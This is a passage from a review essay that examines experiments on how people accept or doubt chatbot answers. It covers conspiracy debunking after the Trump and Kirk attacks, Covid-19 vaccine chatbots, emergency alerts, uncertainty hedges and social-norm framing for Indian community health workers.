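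| Preparation | Change while preparing | Change after the false essay | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

People lost much less certainty after reading the false essay when they had talked to Forty first than when they had no preparation. The chatbot's advantage over reading and writing became statistically significant only after Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how easily each person was swayed without preparation.

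That adjustment is puzzling because it subtracts the same number from a person's chatbot score and reading score, which should leave the difference between them unchanged. The columns of the table don't add up either. For the chatbot, the first two changes add up to −0.26, but the figure for the whole lesson is −1.35, and reading did best over the whole lesson. The likely reason is that the researchers removed different extreme scores for different measures. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics, none of the three methods had a detectable benefit.

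Even a clear benefit would not have shown that people had become better at judging information. Forty rehearsed the same misconceptions that the false essay promoted immediately afterward. Nobody read a persuasive *true* essay that contradicted something they believed, so the experiment couldn't show whether people had become more discerning or just harder to persuade.

### Judging new claims alone

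Some evidence suggests that debunking one claim also reduces belief in others. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief in a set of 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about three points, although each conversation dealt with only one theory. The change was small, and participants may have become warier of conspiracy theories in general without getting better at assessing evidence.

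*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* followed 67 people for four weeks to test how well they could tell real news from fake. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated fakes. They discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and then judged new items on their own.

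With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But participants did not learn to do better without it. When they judged new items alone straight after using the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy before using it in each session also fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, though this fall could have been due to chance.

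The decline after using the chatbot came almost entirely from fake news items. The reported trend implies that accuracy on these items fell by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. Participants were therefore accepting more fake news without accepting more real news, which means they had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more willing to believe news in general.

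It is less certain that the chatbot caused the loss, because no group did the same task without AI. Participants may have become tired or bored with judging headlines. Their accuracy partly recovered by the start of the next session, so fatigue or a brief habit of relying on the chatbot seems more likely than lasting damage to their skills.

The chatbot also gave people little reason to learn. The researchers had already removed the six items it misjudged, so it was very reliable on the rest. In conversations where participants started out wrong, they changed their answer 81% of the time. They also judged their own learning poorly. Eighteen participants who had doubted that the chatbot would be a useful teacher later said it had taught them, although the group's unaided accuracy had not improved.

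People might learn more from a chatbot that asks guiding questions than from one that supplies answers. When the chatbot asked such questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation (r = −0.18) but better on new ones afterwards (r = 0.29). The second correlation only just reached significance, and the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so it may be due to chance. The researchers also did not assign the questions at random, so the chatbot may have asked more of them when people were already thinking carefully.

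## How do people treat chatbot information in a crisis?

People accept corrections from a chatbot during a crisis, though the effects are often small and may not last. We know much less about how they respond to its errors. In most experiments on pandemics and breaking news, the chatbot gave correct information, and researchers measured how much people came to agree with it.

### What a crisis changes

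Within a week of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, half of Americans had heard claims that the shooting was staged, and 11% believed them, according to a survey cited in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The gunman was dead and had left no manifesto, and there was no official account of his motives to check rumours against.

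A chatbot's language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it has no information about yesterday's attack unless someone supplies it or the model searches for it. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories, therefore included some that were still emerging when the researchers collected their data, such as the claim that the shooting was staged. It notes that chatbots have limited data on such theories.

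Users are also less able to judge the answers in a crisis, partly because they may not have time to check them. People with little mental capacity to spare are more prone to automation bias, the assumption that a machine must be right, according to research cited by Kellij and Kerstholt in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*.

When facts are unsettled, people can make more errors even if their trust in a chatbot stays the same. The user in the earlier example accepted 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones, which gave her a discernment (d′) of 1.10. Suppose that in a crisis true and false answers sound more alike, so her d′ falls to 0.60 while her general readiness to accept answers does not change. She then accepts fewer true answers (about 72%) and more false ones (about 50%).

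People don't necessarily choose a suitable chatbot for information in a crisis. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* analysed two years of conversations with a commercial social chatbot and found that people used it to learn about the pandemic, although it was not designed for that.

### Chatbots against articles in the pandemic

*Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science* (Wang and Tanes-Ehle, 2022) tested whether a chatbot could correct a conspiracy theory better than an article could. The study took place in June 2021 with 189 Americans who believed or were unsure about at least one of two claims: that someone had engineered the Covid-19 virus from HIV genes and released it on purpose, and that climate scientists manipulate their data. Participants either read an article or talked to one of two scripted chatbots that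 gave the same information. One chatbot expressed more empathy, for example by acknowledging that many people found the subject confusing. The article's author and both chatbots were all named Alex Brown.

The table shows how far agreement with the false claim fell on a seven-point scale.

| Source of the correction | Covid-19 claim (101 people) | Climate claim (88 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.52 | 0.16 |
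| Chatbot with more empathy | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Chatbot with less empathy | 0.03 | 0.29 |

On Covid-19, the article was more persuasive than the less empathetic chatbot, although people found both chatbots more pleasant to use. Wang and Tanes-Ehle call this the paradox of interactivity. Participants rated the chatbots slightly more credible than the article (about 6.1 against 5.6 on an eight-point scale), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

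The Covid-19 result is fragile. The difference between the article and the less empathetic chatbot had a p-value of 0.02, which would rise to about 0.06 after a standard correction for comparing three groups in pairs. On climate, the groups did not differ detectably, and any difference was in the opposite direction. However, the researchers excluded 31 people who could not identify a picture shown at the end of the chat, while readers of the article faced no such test. The chatbot groups may therefore have contained more attentive people, which would have biased the results in the chatbots' favour.

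Wang and Tanes-Ehle suggest that people became more attached to their views by typing them out, and that the scripted chatbot could not answer their objections. They recommend using articles for new issues on which people are still forming opinions. But if their explanation is right, the problem is with chatbots that ask for objections and can't answer them, and modern language models might not have this problem.

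A French chatbot let people choose their objections to COVID-19 vaccines from a menu. In late December 2020, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) recruited 701 people for *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* and let some of them use the chatbot, which answered 51 common questions about the vaccines. People who selected "Why should I trust you?" could read who the researchers were and who had paid for the work. *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, compares 338 chatbot users with 305 people who read only a short paragraph about vaccines.

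The Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that after a few minutes with a chatbot, the share of users with a positive view of the vaccines rose from 43% to 59%, and the share who said they would refuse one fell from 36% to 29%. The control group hardly changed. But one to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The chatbot's users may have gone back to their earlier views, or they may have kept their new ones while the control group became more positive too, because the French media were covering the vaccination campaign intensively by then. The researchers lean towards the second explanation but cannot rule out the first.

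The chatbot's information also reached other people. About 45% of users said they had since tried to persuade someone of their position on the vaccines, and 72% of those, or roughly a third of all users, had used what the chatbot told them. This chatbot's information was accurate, but false vaccine information from a chatbot might spread the same way.

The French experiment compared a long exchange with a 93-word text, so its users may have changed their minds simply because they received more information. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, tested this with 716 people in the UK who opposed the vaccines or were neutral about them. Everyone read four dialogues based on the French material. Half chose which questions to read about, and the other half received a random selection.

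Both groups became more favourable to the vaccines, and letting participants choose the questions made no detectable difference. Overall, the share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53% to 44%. Both groups had the dialogues, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions twice. Still, the result suggests that detailed answers matter more than control over the conversation. Every participant also read a statement about the researchers' independence, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

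### Sounding attentive

In *Using Chatbots to Correct COVID-19 Misinformation*, a University of Illinois thesis, Gong (2022) first tested a correcting chatbot on 42 students. They read a false claim that people should disinfect fruit and vegetables with diluted bleach to avoid Covid-19. Half then asked a chatbot about the claim, and the others asked only about unrelated subjects. The correction reduced belief in the claim and willingness to act on it.

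The main experiment took place in autumn 2021 with 791 unvaccinated Americans. Gong showed them the false claim that mRNA vaccines might alter human DNA and then assigned them to one of four chatbots. A basic version gave its whole correction at once. An interactive version repeated the user's question, gave a short answer and asked whether they wanted to know more. An empathetic version acknowledged the user's worries, and the fourth was both interactive and empathetic.

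The interactive features made the chatbot seem more interactive, and people who saw it that way gave up more of the false belief. The empathetic features made the chatbot seem more empathetic, which was associated with a larger rise in willingness to be vaccinated but no detectable change in the false belief. These gains were small. For example, the interactive chatbot scored 0.53 points higher than the basic one for perceived interactivity, and each extra point was associated with a 0.17-point greater fall in belief:

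0.53 × 0.17 ≈ 0.09 points

Even this effect is partly correlational, because Gong, like Liao and Sundar, could randomly assign the chatbot's features but not people's perceptions of them.

Of the 503 people who used one of the two interactive versions, 181 (36%) declined the offer of further information. Their false belief fell by 0.5 to 0.6 points less than that of people who used the basic chatbot, after allowing for how interactive and empathetic each chatbot seemed. They may have missed the more persuasive half of the answer, or they may have declined because they had already decided not to believe it. Gong analysed them separately from the people who accepted, so the figures for the interactive versions with the full correction come only from people who chose to hear more. The people who clicked the optional button in the ginger experiment had likewise chosen to check.

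The experiment may also have lost many of its most sceptical participants, who are the kind of users a public health chatbot needs to persuade. Gong excluded 337 of the 1,155 people recruited because they had not followed the instructions for using the chatbot. Most of the listed reasons were harmless, such as asking the question twice or wishing the computer a nice day, but one was commenting on the information, such as by saying "This sounds like propaganda".

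### Trust in the organisation behind the chatbot

During a health emergency, people may judge a chatbot partly by who runs it. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) examines Florence, a chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) offered as a source of information on Covid-19 vaccines. In early 2023, 416 Americans who had used chatbots before spent at least five minutes asking Florence set questions about the vaccines, then filled in a questionnaire.

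People who found Florence more competent (β = 0.46) and more caring (β = 0.38) also tended to think that the WHO listened to the public. Those who thought the WHO listened were more willing to have a vaccine or booster (β = 0.55). The survey can't show that a good chatbot makes people trust the organisation and then follow its advice. Everyone used Florence and answered all the questions in one session, and Lan and colleagues did not measure what people thought of the WHO beforehand. Someone who already trusted the WHO would probably have liked its chatbot and wanted the vaccine anyway.

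People who worried about the privacy and security of the chatbot Florence tended to have a lower opinion of the WHO, except those who felt that Covid-19 misinformation affected them personally. Lan and colleagues suggest that these people may put up with their doubts about a chatbot because they need the information. The difference between the two groups was small, but it fits the idea that people in a crisis may use a source they do not fully trust.

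Willingness to be vaccinated is only a trust intention. The best evidence on reliance comes from *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, a preregistered trial with 249,705 people that used health ministry records to check who was vaccinated. A WhatsApp chatbot raised uptake by 1.6 percentage points compared with no message, and by one point compared with a one-way reminder. The 1.6-point increase more than tripled the rate in the no-message group, so fewer than 0.8% of that group must have been vaccinated during the trial.

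The Argentine chatbot was designed to make getting a vaccination easier. It may have helped mostly people who already wanted one and needed to know where to go, so its success is weak evidence that a chatbot can overcome a false belief about vaccines. But it does show that a small proportion of people will act on a chatbot's practical information in an emergency, which can be many people in a large population.

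### In the days after an attack

Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested debunking conversations in two experiments, the first 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Trump's life and the second 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described what they thought had happened. The researchers analysed those whose accounts were, or might be, conspiratorial, which left 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

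Some participants chatted for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini model instructed to talk them out of their theory. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event with references to news organisations. A third group debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table gives the effect of the debunking conversation in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome and comparison | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
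|---|---|---|
| Belief in own theory, compared with unrelated chat | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in own theory, compared with list of facts | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Trust in official explanation, compared with unrelated chat | +2.4 (no detectable effect) | +5.1 |
| Trust in official explanation, compared with list of facts | −0.1 (no detectable effect) | +2.2 (no detectable effect) |

The conversations lowered belief only about half as much as conversations about long-standing theories, which had lowered it by 12 to 17 points. Republicans initially believed the conspiracy theories more strongly, but the effect did not differ reliably between parties.

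The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point compared with the unrelated chat. Conversation clearly worked better than static text in this experiment, whereas in the Covid-19 experiment the article worked better than a scripted chatbot. The difference in chatbot technology probably explains much of this contrast, because Gemini could respond to a participant's particular suspicion and the scripted chatbot could not. The texts also differed. Wang and Tanes-Ehle used an article that argued against the false claim, while a list of facts leaves readers to work out for themselves what is wrong with their theory.

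Both attacks took place after the model's training data ended, so the researchers put facts about them into its instructions. The facts came from major news organisations and were separated into what reporters had confirmed, what investigators had ruled out and what nobody yet knew. In the Trump experiment, this was the model's only information about the shooting. In the Kirk experiment, it could also search the web to verify facts. The results therefore show what a carefully prepared chatbot can do, and an ordinary chatbot may do much worse on the same day.

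With few facts available about the attempt on Trump, the model used facts and logic in a smaller share of its sentences than in conversations about older theories (9.7 percentage points less). It more often urged people to be cautious while little was known, pointed them to credible sources or asked what evidence would change their minds. After Kirk's killing, when more information was public, it argued much as it did about older theories. The researchers did not assign these approaches at random, so we can't tell which of them persuaded people. The theories were also only days old, and people may have had little evidence of their own to defend.

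More people abandoned the debunking conversation than the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 dropped out of it, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from the list of facts. Costello and colleagues sensibly counted the dropouts as not having changed their minds, but if some left annoyed and with stronger beliefs than before, the true effect would be smaller. The debunking conversation's advantage over the unrelated chat mostly holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, but its advantage over the list of facts in the Trump experiment is less certain.

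Some of the scepticism may have carried over to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police charged another man with trying to kill him. The odds of thinking that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among those who had had the debunking conversation as among the others. But the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

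The experiments don't show whether the conversations improved people's discernment, because the chatbot always argued against a conspiracy. Early official accounts can be wrong, and people do occasionally conspire. If investigators first announced that a gunman acted alone and found an accomplice two weeks later, a chatbot supplied with the first announcement would before then have argued people out of a correct suspicion. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be actual conspiracies. They hope that debunking would fail in those cases, at least if evidence of the conspiracy were available, but such evidence is often unavailable in the first week.

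Urging caution is safer than arguing for a particular account. Someone who hears that the motive is still unknown has little to unlearn when investigators discover it. But they also learn less, which may be why the conversations about Trump did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation.

### When the chatbot denied the killing

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. This was roughly 3% of the debunking conversations, to which about half of the 1,982 participants were assigned. The model made this error even though its instructions contained the facts and it was allowed to search the web. It probably relied on its training data, in which Kirk was still alive. A model instructed to fight misinformation may also be especially likely to treat an unexpected event as a rumour.

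Only seven of the 34 conversations were with people the researchers counted as conspiracy believers. Most of the others seem to have been with people who held no conspiracy theory. They had an accurate belief about a murder that had been in the news for a week, and the chatbot contradicted it.

Leaving out these conversations made no substantial difference to the immediate results, but seven believers are far too few to show how people react to such an error. Most people would probably have rejected it because they had seen the news, and some may have trusted the chatbot less afterwards. A subtler mistake would be harder to catch. After the assassination attempt on Trump, people online misidentified the gunman. A user who asked a chatbot for the gunman's name and got one of these wrong names would have had no prior knowledge to check it against.

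### Fires and emergency alerts

Physical emergencies leave even less time for checking. Kellij and Kerstholt, of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, studied how people judge a chatbot that assists a first responder. Their 606 Dutch-speaking participants watched a video of just under two minutes in which the responder asked a chatbot about a building fire. They imagined themselves in the responder's place and rated how likely they were to send in a team, wait for help or do nothing.

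The chatbot wrote in either a human-like or a machine-like style. Some participants learned nothing about its reliability, some learned that it was right about 75% of the time, and some also saw colours marking which parts of its answers were more and less certain.

Neither the style nor the reliability information significantly changed how much people trusted the chatbot or what they chose to do. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in all six groups. People who had heard nothing about the chatbot's reliability may have trusted it very slightly more, but the published figures for this result are inconsistent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.072, whereas its F statistic implies about 0.044.

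The reliability information may have made so little difference because it roughly matched what people already assumed. Those who received none estimated the chatbot was right 68% to 69% of the time, and those told it was right 75% of the time estimated 70% to 73%. Many also missed or forgot the information. Only about half of the people who received the general figure, and 62% of those who also saw the colours, remembered learning anything about reliability. A warning that a chatbot was right only 30% of the time might have had more effect.

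The human-like style may have had a disadvantage. Among people who saw it, those given reliability information scored about 4.8 to 5.0 out of 7 on questions about the video and instructions, compared with 5.6 for those who were not. The questions covered details a responder has to get right, such as how many people were inside the building. With the machine-like style, the reliability information made no detectable difference. Kellij and Kerstholt point out that the machine-like chatbot used fewer words, which may have made the facts easier to remember.

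These participants were also calmer and more careful than people in a real emergency would be. They were members of an online panel, and the researchers excluded 309 people who spent too little time on the instructions or the video. Someone at a fire may have to skim. Participants never found out whether the chatbot was right, so the experiment measured their trust in its answers but not their ability to tell good information from bad.

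Older people at home may first learn of an emergency from an alert they did not ask for. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 Americans with an average age of 66 followed illustrated stories with sound about Arthur, an older man, and his voice assistant, Robin. Robin gave either a routine reminder or an emergency alert and explained why, citing either something Arthur had told it before or live data from sensors in his home.

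For routine reminders, the type of explanation made no detectable difference. For emergency alerts, explanations based on sensor data raised trust by 0.25 points and self-reported reliance by 0.36 points, both on five-point scales. One participant preferred the version of Robin that "used verifiable data input", which is sensible because what Arthur said last week is weak evidence that something is wrong now.

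However, the alerts did not vary in accuracy. An alert that cites a kitchen sensor would probably sound just as convincing if the sensor were faulty, and Arthur can check it only by going to the kitchen. The study also used "reliance" to mean what participants said they would do after watching someone else's emergency, which is closer to a trust intention. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe behaviour using storyboards.

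Robin's manner also affected trust, as much in emergencies as in routine reminders. People trusted a warm, polite Robin more than a blunt one, but did not rate it as more intelligent. Some described the blunt Robin as rude or condescending. Citing sensor data raised trust most clearly when Robin was blunt or reserved.

Believing a false fire alert at home may be a minor problem. If ignoring a real fire is a hundred times worse than walking to the kitchen for nothing, Arthur should get up even if the alert is right only about one time in a hundred. The responder in the Dutch video faces a harder choice, because acting on a false report could kill the team sent into the burning building, and ignoring a true one could kill the people inside.

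## What makes people doubt false answers without rejecting true ones?

Most measures researchers have tried make people doubt true and false answers about equally, so people become more skeptical without getting better at telling the two apart. The main exceptions are links to sources, first-person statements of uncertainty from the chatbot, and official wording addressed to trained health workers. The evidence for each comes mostly from one experiment.

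### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong. The engine never hedged for one group, but for two others a random half of its answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's unclear, but it seems".

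| Engine's wording | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| "It's unclear" on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |

When answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure," people accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Kim and colleagues had planned to test this difference, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to blame the difficulty of the question or conflicting information, while those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system.

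The improvement in discernment is puzzling because the hedges were placed at random, so they gave no information about whether an answer was right. When the engine hedged an answer in the first person, people accepted 89% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, compared with just over 92% and 56% when the same engine did not hedge. Discernment (d′) was almost the same in both cases, so a hedge on a particular answer only made people more reluctant to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. But people who used this engine were more discerning than people whose engine never hedged, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing the engine admit doubt may have made them more careful, although the groups did not differ detectably in how much they used links or searched the web. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Kim and colleagues' separate analysis of right and wrong answers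 was exploratory.

The hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on false answers. The user in the earlier example accepts 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. Suppose a hedge raises her threshold by 0.5. If the chatbot hedges half its answers at random, she accepts about 72% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones. If it instead hedges 20% of its true answers and 60% of its false ones, she accepts more of the true ones, about 77%, and slightly fewer of the false ones, about 30%.

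### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Language models have some of the information needed to hedge wrong answers more than right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with people's estimates of whether the answer was correct. It measured discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

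Changing the explanations affected people's confidence a good deal. They were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less so with "I am somewhat sure" and least with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The discernment score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that contained only a statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that this difference was probably not real.

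Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. On those trials, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that chose its wording to match its confidence.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who correctly doubt an answer may still not have a better one, but for many health questions the doubt is useful if it leads them to ask a pharmacist.

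Chatbots don't necessarily hedge in the right places in ordinary use. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models answering in English were *less* accurate when they used words of certainty. Yet in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of answers introduced by "I am certain it's" and 4% of those introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These figures suggest that misplaced certainty could do a lot of damage, though they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

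### Confidence labels, shaded words and links

A company could display the chatbot's confidence separately from the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose five times the correct one. Many answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

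On a five-point accuracy scale, people gave answers randomly labelled high-confidence an average rating of 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. The labels' effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The same participants rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62 on average, so the labels influenced them about as much as whether the answer was true. Labels that were always correct would therefore widen the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers by only about 0.15 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation. People were also more sceptical of medical answers, whether right or wrong.

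People disagree about what a confidence label means, which is part of the difficulty. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would give her a reason not to check it herself.

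More detailed displays have not solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy.

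The shading made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right (89%, compared with 83% without any display) and wrong (57%, compared with 52%). The diagram left acceptance almost unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have used the display as a substitute for outside evidence. It was a poor substitute because the scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

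In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations increased reliance on both, much as written explanations did in the melanoma experiment. This makes sense if people read the sources, because a good source supports a true answer and contradicts a false one. But most participants in the coffee experiment never opened a link, and Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust. Links can therefore also make a chatbot's false answers more convincing to people who only glance at the links.

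### Advice from a colleague or a health department

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested whether people judge the same advice differently depending on whom it seems to come from. Their participants were 61 ASHAs, women who serve as community health workers, in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often with limited training and little supervision.

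The workers saw WhatsApp mock-ups of four chatbots. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral chatbot gave only the answer. ASHA-Bot said that 84% of ASHAs in the area gave the vaccine at birth. ASHA-Friend-Bot attributed the advice to a colleague called Radhika. Health-Dept-Bot used the health department's emblem and began its answer with "As per Health Department guidelines".

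Each worker judged four exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice, which was wrong about half the time. Wadhwa and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of wrong answers that workers said they would follow. They calculated "calibrated trust" by subtracting this from the share of right answers that workers would follow:

Calibrated trust = P(follow | right answer) − P(follow | wrong answer)

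This is a simple measure of discernment, and a negative score means workers would follow wrong advice more often than right advice. Two of the exchanges were about routine questions with clear answers. The other two were more ambiguous, because the official answer conflicted with what workers could easily do.

| Version | Routine: right followed | Routine: wrong followed | Routine: calibrated trust | Ambiguous: right followed | Ambiguous: wrong followed | Ambiguous: calibrated trust |
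|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

Workers were by far the least likely to follow wrong answers when they came from the official version, and there was no sign that they rejected more of its right answers. Each percentage rests on only 11 to 21 judgements, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Judging by the percentages, workers followed two of 25 wrong answers from the official version and 34 of 36 from the colleague version across both kinds of task.

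Workers told the researchers that the official version's stiff language stood out from their usual messages, so they slowed down and compared the advice with what they knew. The friendly version seemed to confirm what a worker already did, and she could agree without thinking.

In the ambiguous tasks, a mother might want to give birth in a health facility while her family objected. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. Some workers were unsure what to do and treated a colleague's experience as evidence that the advice suited villages like theirs. The official version instead reminded them of their training. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity intensified the effects of framing, but their evidence is weak. In these tasks, the official version's results hardly changed, while workers followed more wrong advice from the two versions that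 cited other ASHAs. Those increases could be due to chance because there were so few answers per version.

The official wording may also have worked because it made the advice easier to check. A trained worker can remember whether the health department tells her to stop counselling, but she has no way to know whether a colleague once stopped, and a true story about a colleague may still be bad advice. If that is the reason, official wording would protect the general public much less, since most people don't know the guidelines. In the Singapore fact-checking experiment, government endorsement did not have this benefit. A dishonest operator could also use official wording for any falsehood.

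The measure that Wadhwa and colleagues call behavioural is a trust intention, because workers read a mock-up and only said what they would do. Workers might also avoid the official version if they had a choice. When they chose which chatbot they preferred, the official version won 11 of its 61 comparisons, while the colleague version won 53. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest using a colleague's voice while workers are exploring a subject and an official one when they are about to act. Nobody has yet tested whether workers would still pause once the official style became familiar.

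### Teaching people how chatbots work

Before ChatGPT, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Wellesley College held online workshops in which children and parents programmed agents for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. *Learning Affects Trust* (Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) analysed surveys of 49 participants from eight countries. After the programming session, those who had never studied AI thought conversational agents were right more often than they had thought before it. Their rating moved from 2.88 to 2.47 on a five-point scale where 1 meant "always right".

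A companion paper, *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2023), found that children's trust in agents' correctness rose after a second day spent on technology's impact on society. Participants also trusted Alexa more than their parents or friends to give correct information. Both differences were small and could be due to chance, because the researchers compared many subgroups. Neither paper tested whether anyone became better at spotting a false answer.

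Later research suggests that a short lesson is not enough to keep people from relying on a chatbot's wrong answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 study whose title states that a short AI literacy intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". Yazan and colleagues had also found that people who knew more about chatbots were not detectably less likely to agree with a wrong answer.

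Lessons can change people's opinion of AI without changing how much it influences them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of AI misinformation on people's reasoning. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied persuasion rather than false answers. People who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but trust fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points).

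Teaching people to write better prompts may also help by improving the answers they receive. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After people were trained in prompting, the assistant copied fewer of their mistaken rankings. But errors still spread through the conversations, so the training did not give people a reliable way to recognise bad advice.

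### Why searching the web can mislead

Checking a chatbot's answers elsewhere seems the obvious way to catch false ones. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, nearly 95% said they checked answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Looking for more information online was one of the most common methods.

Search can work well on established medical facts. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 114 people answered the questions without AI, and nearly all of them searched the web. They got 74.2% right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. The gap is partly due to the AI being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the figures imply that they would do better with its unhedged answers than without AI once it was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, that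 threshold would fall to about 58%.

But searching online to evaluate a false news article can make people more likely to believe it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found this effect across five experiments, concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality results. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but its effect on true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. So for obscure stories, searching seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, true or false.

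What the search turns up probably explains the difference. There are many reliable pages about common diseases, but a search for a new rumour may return mostly sites that repeat it. Someone who checks a chatbot's false claim could even find the page the claim came from. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more websites also did not make people more accurate.

### How the measures compare

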